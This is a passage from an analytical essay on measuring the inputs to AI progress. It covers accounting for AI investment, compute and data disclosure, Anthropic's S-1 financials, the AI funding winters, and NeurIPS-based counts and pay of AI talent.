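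International accounting rules also make machines easier to measure than know-how. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates that companies bought about $180 billion of AI chips in 2025, which the accounts record as investment in equipment. The benefits of reorganising work around AI or training staff to use it may last just as long, but official accounts generally leave this investment out. A 2025 revision of the rules lets some long-term cloud computing contracts count as investment by the customer, but pay-per-use access is still a running cost. Brookings' *Counting AI* similarly criticises national accounts for still treating AI models and curated datasets as operating costs.

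Unmeasured inputs still affect the totals. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) explains that in the US industry accounts, these inputs show up in total factor productivity, the growth left over after statisticians account for labour, capital and materials. The "algorithmic progress" in studies of AI is a similar residual, and it can include errors in the compute estimates as well as better data and engineering.

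Even complete accounts in dollars would not show what a dollar buys. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, estimate the American AI economy at roughly $250 billion in 2025. They also estimate that quality-adjusted AI production grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, and that algorithmic progress was the largest cause. No budget grew nearly that fast, so the growth figure depends mostly on the quality adjustment, which is a judgement about how much better the product has become.

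### Data is hard to count, and compute is getting harder

Data isn't easy to measure, even though it goes directly into training. Anyone who has the files can count the tokens, but tokens differ in value. A second copy of a web page adds to the count while teaching the model very little. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to pruning, removing duplicates and choosing the data carefully.

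*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Of its 100 questions, 20 are about data and 9 are about compute, which shows how much more there is to ask about data. One question is about what the model cost, and another is about how the company organises the employees who work on it.

Companies have become less willing to answer such questions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Wan and colleagues also changed many of the questions between the two editions, which may explain part of the fall. But AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies in the index, disclosed training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

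The formula C ≈ 6ND requires a parameter count and a token count, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither for several of their largest models. Stanford HAI points out that the leading labs have stopped reporting parameter counts, so the reported counts have stayed near one trillion for three years and misleadingly suggest a plateau.

Analysts then have to rely on news reports about hardware, or work backwards from how well a model does on benchmarks. The errors can be very large. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three classes, whose 90% ranges extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4, probably the most discussed model of its time, is in the class with the widest range.

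Developers still know how much compute they use to train their models. The European Commission calls training compute "straightforward for providers to estimate", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. European law relies on developers' estimates. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP or seems likely to, and must supply its estimate and the method behind it. Regulators may therefore have much better figures than the public. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025.

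But a disclosed figure for the final run can leave out most of a developer's R&D compute. Final runs accounted for under a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. Post-training compute is also hard to estimate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the scores they receive. Failed attempts use compute too, so the total depends on the number and length of all the attempts. Epoch AI finds too little public data on post-training compute to work out a reliable trend.

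The compute a model needs when people use it varies from one request to the next, so it has no single value. An analyst who compares two models by training compute alone may miss much of why one does better.

### Do analysts overrate compute?

Analysts may give compute too much credit simply because they can see it. OpenAI estimated that Neural Architecture Search, a Google project that trained 12,800 networks to find a good design automatically, used 22 or 31 petaflop/s-days of compute, depending on the method of calculation. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) The Transformer used 0.089. A chart of compute would put Neural Architecture Search at least 240 times as high as the Transformer, even though the Transformer became the basis of modern language models. OpenAI mentioned the Transformer in an appendix on important results that needed little compute.

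The companies with the most chips also tend to have the most money and some of the best researchers, so anyone who compares them by compute alone will credit compute with some of what the researchers did. Suppose a model's score rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and labs with ten times the compute also have methods twice as efficient. Their effective compute is then 20 times as high. An analyst who sees only the tenfold difference in FLOP will overstate the effect of compute by 30%, because log 20 is 1.3 times log 10.

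Random errors in the compute estimates have the opposite effect. If many of the figures are wrong by a factor of three or ten, the points on the graph spread out sideways and the fitted line becomes flatter, so compute seems to matter less than it does. Without better data, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Defenders of compute can reply that it is used because it predicts results. OpenAI measured the compute used in single training runs, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of the largest data centre, because it expected that number to be the best guide to how powerful models were. Later work supports this, at least for models of the same kind. According to Epoch AI, compute can predict benchmark scores when a developer trains increasingly large models in one family. This is better evidence than a comparison between companies, because the methods stay much the same while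 the compute changes. If the same researchers trained all the models, better researchers can't easily explain the improvement.

Compute predicts benchmark scores less accurately when models differ in data or methods, but the two remain correlated. Epoch AI uses this correlation to estimate compute from benchmark scores when a developer doesn't disclose it, and tries to improve the fit by using models of similar algorithmic efficiency. It warns against including these estimates in any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because they are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

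So the reply works well for predicting what more compute would do for a given developer with given methods, but less well for explaining why one developer is ahead of another or why models improve from year to year. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

When a developer keeps its training compute secret, it also hides much of its algorithmic progress, which makes insight harder to measure. Analysts need to know each model's training compute, capability and release date to estimate software progress.

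## Does spending show how much effort goes into AI?

Spending on AI is hard to measure because several different sums are called spending, even though money has a standard unit and companies have to account for it. Suppose a lab raises $10 billion in January, signs a five-year computing contract worth $8 billion in March, and uses $1 billion of that computing by December. It pays $600 million of the bill that year and the rest the next. A journalist could truthfully report any of these four figures, but only the $1 billion roughly reflects how much the lab did that year.

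### Anthropic opens its books

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a good example because it had to publish its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, 2026. An American company must file this form before it can sell shares to the public. The figures below come from the filing, as reported in Parekh's *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

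| Sum | Amount |
|---|---|
| Raised from investors to date | $141.1 billion |
| Financing received, January to June 2026 | $110.8 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, end of June | $131.7 billion |
| Revenue, January to June | $16.3 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense, January to June | $8.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure, January to June | $0.5 billion |
| Operating loss, January to June | $0.7 billion |
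| Cash generated by operations, January to June | $3.9 billion |
| Net loss, January to June | $80.7 billion |

(Tully puts the cash at $122 billion, perhaps using a narrower definition.)

Anthropic still had 93% of the money it had raised, all but $9.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company "has spent very little money", which is true of its investors' money. But its compute bill for six months was almost as large as the $9.4 billion, and customers now pay most of the bills. Parekh calculates that in early 2025 Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, so investors had to cover the difference. By the second quarter of 2026 it was spending 48 cents. Funding is now a poor guide to how much computing Anthropic can afford, though it was once a rough one.

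Funding announcements can also overlap. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion. According to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), this included $15 billion of earlier commitments. Adding up the announcements would count that money twice.

### Commitments are not spending

Reporters who read the same filing reached different totals for the computing Anthropic had agreed to buy. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion for cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts $417 billion for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027 and another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts later. Tully finds $630 billion in seven contracts, and Parekh and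 Mowshowitz each arrive at about $800 billion.

The totals differ partly because some include leases and others don't. Some of the spending was also uncertain. Parekh noted that an October draft of the filing included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, which leaves almost $190 billion that it might never spend.

Even the firm commitments are weak evidence of present effort, because some contracts run for as long as 20 years. Anthropic would need 35 years to spend $630 billion at its rate in the first half of 2026, or about 16 years at its rate in the third quarter, when its computing and infrastructure costs reached almost $10 billion. The commitments are better evidence of how much Anthropic expects to grow. They also change quickly. InterCapital, an investment firm, had earlier listed a deal with SpaceX worth up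 to $45 billion, and Forlini reports that a series of deals had raised that to $120.5 billion by October.

### Research, staff and stock

It is harder to establish how much of Anthropic's compute goes to research. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, serving customers cost $2.4 billion and computing for research and development cost $9.7 billion. The second figure can't be for computing alone, because EconoTimes reports $8.945 billion for all compute and infrastructure. It may be the whole research budget, including wages. If the $2.4 billion is correct, at least $6.5 billion of compute went to something other than serving paying customers. Most of that was presumably research, though it could also include free use of Claude.

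Staff costs are clearer. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, uses the amended S-1 that Anthropic filed on November 2 to calculate that the average employee cost $106,920 a month between July and September. The calculation divides the quarter's $1.7 billion bill among the 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, so the true average was higher if the workforce grew during the quarter. The average covers salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, so it doesn't show what a researcher costs. Anthropic spent nearly six times as much on computing and infrastructure as on staff.

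Companies like Anthropic also pay their employees partly in shares, which uses no cash. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million over six months, but a profit of $1.6 billion excluding stock pay and non-cash gifts to charity, so those two items came to about $2.3 billion. An analyst who ignores stock pay will underestimate the cost of staff, who would presumably want more cash without it. But counting it can also mislead, because if the share price doubles, new grants of the same number of shares cost twice as much, even if the same people do the same work.

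### An $80.7 billion loss with cash coming in

The net loss in the table has almost nothing to do with effort. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Suppose a company borrows $100 on a note that converts into ten shares worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $30 each, the company owes the lender something worth $300. Anthropic's accounting method counts the extra $200 as a loss, although no cash has left the company.

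Revaluations of this kind account for $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion of expense to revaluing agreements to sell notes. The company lost this money on paper because investors thought it had become much more valuable. Over the same six months, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

Net losses can be a misleading measure of how much AI companies spend on research. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge. Measured by net losses, Anthropic's research effort would appear to have risen enormously with its share price.

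### How one payment becomes several investments

Anthropic's capital expenditure was only $482 million because it rents most of its machines. The companies it rents from record their chip purchases as investment, while Anthropic records the rent as a running cost. A survey of capital spending would therefore list the chips under Amazon, Google or Microsoft and show very little spending by Anthropic, the company using them.

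Adding up every company's figures can count the same money more than once. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI lab, the lab might spend it all over time on computing from that company, which buys $7 billion of chips to provide the computing. The lab reports $10 billion in funding, the cloud company $10 billion in revenue and $7 billion in capital spending, and the chipmaker $7 billion in sales. These figures add up to $34 billion, but the chipmaker has made only $7 billion worth of chips.

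Real deals are much like this. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. InterCapital reports that Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion while Anthropic committed over $100 billion to Amazon's cloud. The investment and the cloud contract partly involve the same money, though the arrangement isn't necessarily improper and Anthropic does get the computing.

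Anthropic also plans to lease equipment directly and install it in data centres that partners run. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. If more of this is counted as capital, Anthropic's recorded investment could jump without a matching rise in the computing it uses.

### What counts as AI investment?

The best definition of AI investment depends on the question being asked. The narrowest covers what developers spend on making new models. A wider definition adds the data centres that run those models for users, and an even wider one includes firms that build applications, such as a startup selling legal software based on Claude. If that startup raises $50 million and spends $20 million of it on access to Claude, and Anthropic then spends that $20 million on chips, a total based on the widest definition should include the $20 million only once.

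Bontadini and colleagues separate an upstream sector that produces AI from a downstream sector that uses it. They warn that national totals can mislead because a few frontier developers dominate them. A large increase might mean only that those developers bought more computing power, with little change in how other businesses work.

Much of the spending on AI chips also has little to do with frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including the compute for answering users' questions. The frontier labs together used less than half. Global spending on AI chips is a reasonable measure of how much computing capacity the world is adding, but not of how much effort goes into improving the best models.

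### A dollar doesn't always buy the same thing

To turn spending into an amount of input, one has to divide by a price, and the prices move. Depending on the rent, $1 million buys anything from about 330,000 to 670,000 hours on an Nvidia H800. Wages raise the same problem. If competition for researchers pushes everyone's pay up by half, a lab's research budget can rise by half without a single extra experiment. (It may still be money well spent if the researchers would otherwise leave.)

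For finished AI services, Bontadini and colleagues adjust the price for quality:

adjusted price = observed price ÷ capability index

If a service becomes 20% cheaper and 50% more capable, its quality-adjusted price is 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53, of the old one. A dollar then buys nearly 1.9 times as much capability. This adjustment is useful for measuring what customers get, but using it to measure effort would be circular. The developers' research raised the capability, so the adjusted spending total would count the results of their effort as additional effort.

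### What does a frontier model cost?

The cost of a model depends on how much of the developer's spending is counted toward it. A lab that buys $1 billion of chips and uses them for three months of a four-year working life has used up about $60 million of hardware. Economists call spreading the cost over the chips' working life amortisation. Without it, the lab's first model would seem to cost $1 billion and the next one almost nothing.

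In 2024 Epoch AI broke down the amortised cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Staff pay, including company shares, accounted for 29 to 49% of the total. Chips and the equipment around them made up 47 to 67%, and energy 2 to 6%. The study found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

That breakdown is now mainly of historical interest. It was based on the assumption that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, which was plausible for the models of the time. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, which would make the total about ten times the spending on final runs. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's total also covers models it never released and research that served no particular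 model.

More recent breakdowns describe whole companies. The percentages below come from Epoch AI's figures for total expenses.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for serving users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |

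The Chinese companies' figures come from their own financial documents, while Anthropic's come from press reports that predate its filing. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion. Parekh gives revenue of $4.6 billion and a loss of $7.7 billion, excluding the main revaluation. Those figures would put costs at around $12.3 billion. The press figures may have left out stock pay or other non-cash costs.

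Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai. If those shares apply to the months in the table, final training runs accounted for about 10% of MiniMax's total expenses and 7% of Z.ai's.

The remaining research compute is hard to assign to particular models. An experiment might reveal a better way to choose training data, which the developer then uses in five models. Charging the whole experiment to the first model overstates its cost and understates the cost of the other four. Dividing the charge equally requires knowing in advance how many models will use the result. The yearly R&D total is therefore a better measure of a company's research effort than the cost of any one model, provided the total covers both compute and wages.

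### The funding cuts of the 1970s

Even perfect spending records would not show whether more money makes AI advance faster. Governments have twice cut AI funding sharply enough to provide a rough test, in periods known as AI winters.

The first cuts to AI funding came in the 1970s. James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He argued in his 1973 report that programs that worked on toy problems would fail on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. The council then withdrew support from AI research at most British universities. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 had restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency, DARPA, moved from open-ended grants to projects with specific goals.

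From 1971 to 1976, DARPA spent about $15 million on a speech understanding programme. It paid several research groups to build systems that could recognise connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. The systems were meant to do this within a few times the speech's duration, on a computer that could execute 100 million instructions a second. Researchers were mostly using machines such as the PDP-10, which executed roughly 0.4 million.

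Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, met the goals for vocabulary and accuracy in 1976. But it needed about 28 million instructions to process each second of speech, which took such a PDP-10 more than a minute. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of the day, cost about $8 million, more than half of what DARPA had spent on the entire programme. Although Harpy had met the goals, DARPA declined to fund a follow-up. The money had bought an advance in method, but a practical product still had to wait for cheaper computers.

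Funders cut AI partly because progress was already disappointing, so the slow progress that followed can't simply be blamed on the cuts. The Mansfield Amendment is better evidence of what cuts do, because Congress passed it out of concern about the military's role in research, not because of anything AI researchers had done. But it affected many fields at once, and there was no comparable group of unaffected AI researchers.

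A national cut can also move research elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton, who finished a doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had difficulty finding funding in Britain and went to the United States, where he worked with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams on the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the procedure that most neural networks still use to learn from their errors. His move was a large loss for Britain but may have set the world back very little. In at least one long-run statistical study of AI progress, the funding cuts don't stand out.

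### The second winter

DARPA increased its AI funding again in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on chips, parallel computers and projects such as a driverless vehicle. From 1987, under Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, the agency sharply cut funding for AI research. Commercial funding was also shrinking. Companies had bought computers built to run Lisp, the main AI programming language in America, but cheaper general-purpose workstations could now do the same job.

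Much of the lost money had supported expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists. Research on neural networks continued, including at companies. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal addresses. The network had 64,660 connections, and training it took three days on a Sun workstation, with 23 passes through 7,291 images.

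At six FLOP per connection for each image, the training took about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. AlexNet, which persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks in 2012, used about seven million times as much. Its basic design was recognisably similar, so the researchers of 1989 already had part of the necessary insight, but it also used a much larger collection of labelled images and several newer techniques. Restoring DARPA's budget could have paid for more researchers and ideas, and perhaps brought some of those techniques sooner, but it could not have bought seven million times the compute.

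### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's government, by contrast, spent heavily on AI and got little of what it wanted. In 1982, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project to build machines that could reason, hold conversations and draw on large stores of knowledge. The project cost around ¥54 billion over about a decade. Even the dollar equivalent depends on the year used for conversion, since the total comes to roughly $220 million at the 1982 exchange rate and $425 million at the 1992 rate.

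The money paid for a new institute, ICOT, whose researchers mostly came on loan from Japanese electronics companies. They based their work on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules. Ordinary machines could make perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 such inferences a second, and the project aimed for at least 100 million. ICOT and its partners built parallel computers with up to 512 processors, along with the languages and operating systems to run them.

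This was a considerable engineering achievement. But faster inference didn't supply the knowledge the programs needed, and writing that knowledge down by hand was slow. The special hardware also had to compete with general-purpose processors, which improved every year because they had a much larger market. The project trained researchers and produced a body of work on parallel computing, but it didn't produce a commercially successful line of machines.

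The usual conclusion that Japan backed the wrong idea is probably right, but backing neural networks would not have been enough. Even if each of the 512 processors in the largest machine had performed ten million useful operations a second, a generous estimate, the machine would have completed about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations in a year of uninterrupted work. That is a third of what AlexNet needed. Training AlexNet took about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

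We therefore can't learn much from the cuts or the Fifth Generation project about what would happen if funding fell today. Developers now have methods that improve with more compute, and chips to run them on. When funding was cut in 1974 and 1988, the field mainly lost researchers and ideas, and the effects of that loss might have taken decades to appear. A cut now would also reduce the compute available for the next model, and Anthropic, for example, would still owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing it had agreed to buy.

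## Can talent and skill be counted?

Company accounts show what a lab spends on its staff, but not how many of them can improve a model or how good they are at it. Analysts therefore rely on proxies such as headcounts, degrees, conference papers, pay and moves between employers. Nearly all of these measure talent better than skill, because skill leaves few records.

### Headcounts, job titles and degrees

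Anthropic's headcount of 5,300 includes lawyers and salespeople, and job titles don't help much in picking out the researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". Tambe found that analysts also have no agreed list of AI skills to look for instead.

Another approach is to count everyone who publishes AI research. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that China had 52,000 AI researchers by this measure in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had 3,453 of them and the technology company Tencent only 992. The count omits engineers who keep Tencent's models running but never publish. *Nearly 60% of Top AI Talent Took First Degrees in China* (ifeng, 2026) cites a finding by the research firm Digital Science that China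 has 51,000 active AI researchers and the United States has 14,000. American models are not far behind China's, so this measure is a poor guide to what a country can build.

Degrees measure how many people could work on AI, whether or not they do. In its *AI Talent Report*, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, judged 154 of 2,320 academic fields relevant to AI. The count depends heavily on which fields are included. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but another 1,484 in computer science, and many of those graduates could do the same work. A wide definition counts too many people. Mechanical engineering accounted for 13% of the growth in AI-relevant bachelor's degrees since 2010, though most mechanical engineers will never train a model.

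A count of degrees also leaves out people who learned the work another way. The Council mentions that OpenAI has hired researchers just out of high school. From 2015 to 2022, job advertisements asking for AI software skills grew by 31.7% a year, while relevant doctorates grew by 2.9%. Employers presumably filled many of those jobs with people who had trained in something else. International comparisons are even cruder, because China publishes figures only for broad categories such as "science".

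### Carnegie's count of top researchers

A narrower proxy is authorship at a selective conference. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, defines a top researcher as anyone with a paper accepted at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. It calls this group the "Navy Seals" of the field, though the group includes 25,677 authors on 5,823 papers.

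Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors from their first degree to their current employer. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own details (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). AI tools processed the data and people checked the results. Ma and Yang counted the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin.

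| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Share working in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Share with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |
| Top-ranked institution | Google | Peking University |

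(The decimals in the first two rows come from The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.)

Only 13% of the 2025 group took their first degree in the United States, but 89% of those who did work there. South Korea kept 77% of its own researchers and Europe 60%. Tsinghua University and South Korea's KAIST came second and third in the ranking of institutions, while ETH Zurich and Oxford dropped out of it.

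The study also reports that "in 2025" the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These gains and losses seem to have built up over whole careers rather than in a single year. Subtracting the number of traced authors who took their first degree in each country from the number who work there gives almost the same results, a gain of about 2,180 for the United States and a loss of about 1,690 for China.

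The two countries also get their researchers differently. About 5,860 of the traced authors took their first degree in China, and 69% of them, or about 4,040, work there. They make up around 97% of everyone in the sample who works in China. In the United States, about two thirds of the researchers took their first degree abroad. This fits with IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), which describes a study that found China had little success attracting foreign researchers despite special visas and grants.

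### Is talent "a quantifiable input"?

The Carnegie Endowment calls talent "a quantifiable input". The changes in China's and America's shares since 2022 are too large to be chance. The think tank MacroPolo, which ran the earlier editions, drew 186 papers at random from the 2022 conference and looked up their 867 authors. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of seven percentage points. Even if the 2022 figures understated China's share and overstated America's by seven points each, China's would still have risen, from 34.1%, and America's would still have fallen, from 39.4%.

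Whether China is now ahead is less certain. The larger sample reduces random error, but it appears to consist of authors with complete career histories, who may differ from the rest. About 660 more people in this sample work in China than in the United States, but the study leaves out another 15,400 authors. If the US share of those omitted authors exceeds China's by more than 4.3 percentage points, the United States still leads overall.

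A country's share of authors can also fall while its number of authors rises. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and more than twice as many in 2025. By a rough calculation based on authors per paper, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States rose by at least half.

The shift probably reflects younger researchers who never left China, rather than Chinese researchers leaving America in large numbers. Carnegie describes its work as longitudinal, but each edition looks at a new set of authors. A different study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed the NeurIPS authors of 2019 over time. Of 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still in the United States in 2025 and ten had gone back to China, according to KrASIA. Ma named both a push and a pull, with a "formidable" Chinese industry as the pull, according to *China overtakes US as top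 workplace for AI researchers* (The News International, 2026). The study attributes the push to tighter American visa rules.

A bigger weakness is that many of the people who build the best models don't publish. If a Stanford researcher who usually has a paper at NeurIPS joins Anthropic and stops publishing, the American share falls, even though the researcher is still in the United States and now probably has far more compute. This may also partly explain Google's fall from first place, since the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its staff to publish. If Carnegie's shares hold for all 25,677 authors, China leads by about 1,640 people, a gap the American labs could probably close by having their employees submit more papers.

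Some developers list the people who contributed to a model. According to The Economist, as reported by ifeng, 15% of GPT-5's contributors had a degree from a Chinese university. By comparison, the share of NeurIPS authors in the United States with a Chinese first degree was 38% in 2022 and has since risen to 42%. But ifeng also cites a leaked list on which half of the first members of Meta's new AI lab came from China. OpenAI's list may cover a wider range of jobs, or the companies may hire differently.

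Conference papers are therefore good evidence of where young researchers train and settle, but much weaker evidence of who can build a frontier model. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) compares Meta's best model in October 2026 with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Over the previous three years, the American share of authors had dropped by 12 points. American labs have more chips, and new researchers take years to make a difference, so the count may still prove to be an early sign. But like any headcount, it gives everyone the same weight, so we can learn very little about skill from it.

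### Turnover behind a steady headcount

A lab's headcount can stay the same while most of its people change. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its employees through their second year and Meta 64%. If those rates held for everyone over each two-year period, a lab of 1,000 people would still employ 640 of them after four years at Anthropic's rate and about 410 at Meta's.

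Turnover among the people who matter most can be higher. By 2025, only three of the 14 researchers who wrote Meta's 2023 paper on Llama, its first widely used family of language models, still worked there. Several of those who left had gone to Mistral, a French competitor. Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by former OpenAI employees, lost four co-founders within a year, according to Xinzhiyuan's *Anthropic's CEO Is Worried* (2026). One of them, Lilian Weng, announced on July 27, 2026 that she was leaving because of exhaustion. Two days later, she was reported to be leading research at OpenAI on AI that improves itself.

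Another co-founder, Luke Metz, went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then, in August 2026, to Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). An annual headcount would record each move as one person fewer at one company and one more at another, or miss it if a replacement started in the same year.

It isn't obvious how much a departure harms a lab. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures, and Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google DeepMind in June 2026. In *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, Kahn (2026) reported doubts about whether the lab could stay at the frontier. Its models had already lost their top places on the leaderboards. By October, though, Lambert rated Google's new Gemini 4 Argon roughly level with OpenAI's best model. The people who left may well have worked on Argon before they went.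 If so, any harm would show up only in later models.

### What does a high salary measure?

Unlike a headcount, pay reflects how much employers who know a researcher's work value hiring them, but that can include more than the researcher's contribution. Suppose someone would add $20 million to the value of whichever of two competing labs hired them, and the other lab would lose $30 million. Each lab should be willing to pay up to $50 million, so the bidding could go that high even though the researcher would add only $20 million at either lab.

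Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some departing staff in Britain on paid leave for as long as a year, during which they couldn't join a competitor. Staff on leave do no work for the company, so it is paying only to delay their move to a rival and perhaps to let their knowledge go out of date.

Pay also depends on how much compute the employer has, because the same skill is worth more to a lab with more chips.

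The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had 385 and 883 employees when they published their finances. Dividing their staff costs by those numbers gives about $14,000 per person per month at each company in 2025. Anthropic's average in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times as high. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since they are a year apart and Anthropic's includes shares whose price had risen sharply. Still, Lambert ranks Z.ai's GLM-5.3 ahead of the best model whose weights Meta has released, so the difference in pay seems unlikely to reflect a similar difference in skill.

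A researcher's pay must depend largely on the other offers available. In 2026 Chinese AI and chip companies were giving their engineers shares to keep them, Stan reports, while the American government proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign specialists use. A fee like that makes working in America a weaker alternative for Chinese engineers and could hold down their pay at home. Competition between Chinese employers pushes pay up, but neither the fee nor the competition changes the engineers' ability.

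### Meta's recruitment drive

In 2025 Meta began the most expensive test of what pay can buy. Its Llama 4 model, released that April, had disappointed many developers. In June Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new lab. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then began hiring researchers from competitors.

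OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that those offers were whole pay packages, not signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved to Meta from OpenAI's Zurich office, called the claim that they had received such bonuses "fake news". Altman had an obvious interest in making the offers sound extravagant, and Meta had an obvious interest in playing them down to its existing staff.

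Andrew Tulloch's case shows that a headline pay figure may mean little. Meta offered Tulloch, another Thinking Machines co-founder, a package that could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. That total assumed the highest bonuses and exceptional growth in Meta's share price (ifeng, *Star AI Researcher Once Offered $1.5 Billion by Zuckerberg Leaves Meta*, 2026). Meta disputed the description. Tulloch turned the offer down, joined a few months later on undisclosed terms, and resigned in September 2026 after less than a year. He had put off leaving until Meta launched its new models and assistant, Muse, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026).

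By then Meta had recovered a lot of ground. In September its Muse Spark 1.3 came third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis' index of model capability, behind two Anthropic models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). It was the fourth Muse Spark model in five months. In October Meta released Muse Wonder, which Lambert places behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks. In November the cheaper Muse Ember, which was not at the frontier, scored eight points less than Muse Wonder but cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Its main weakness was factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

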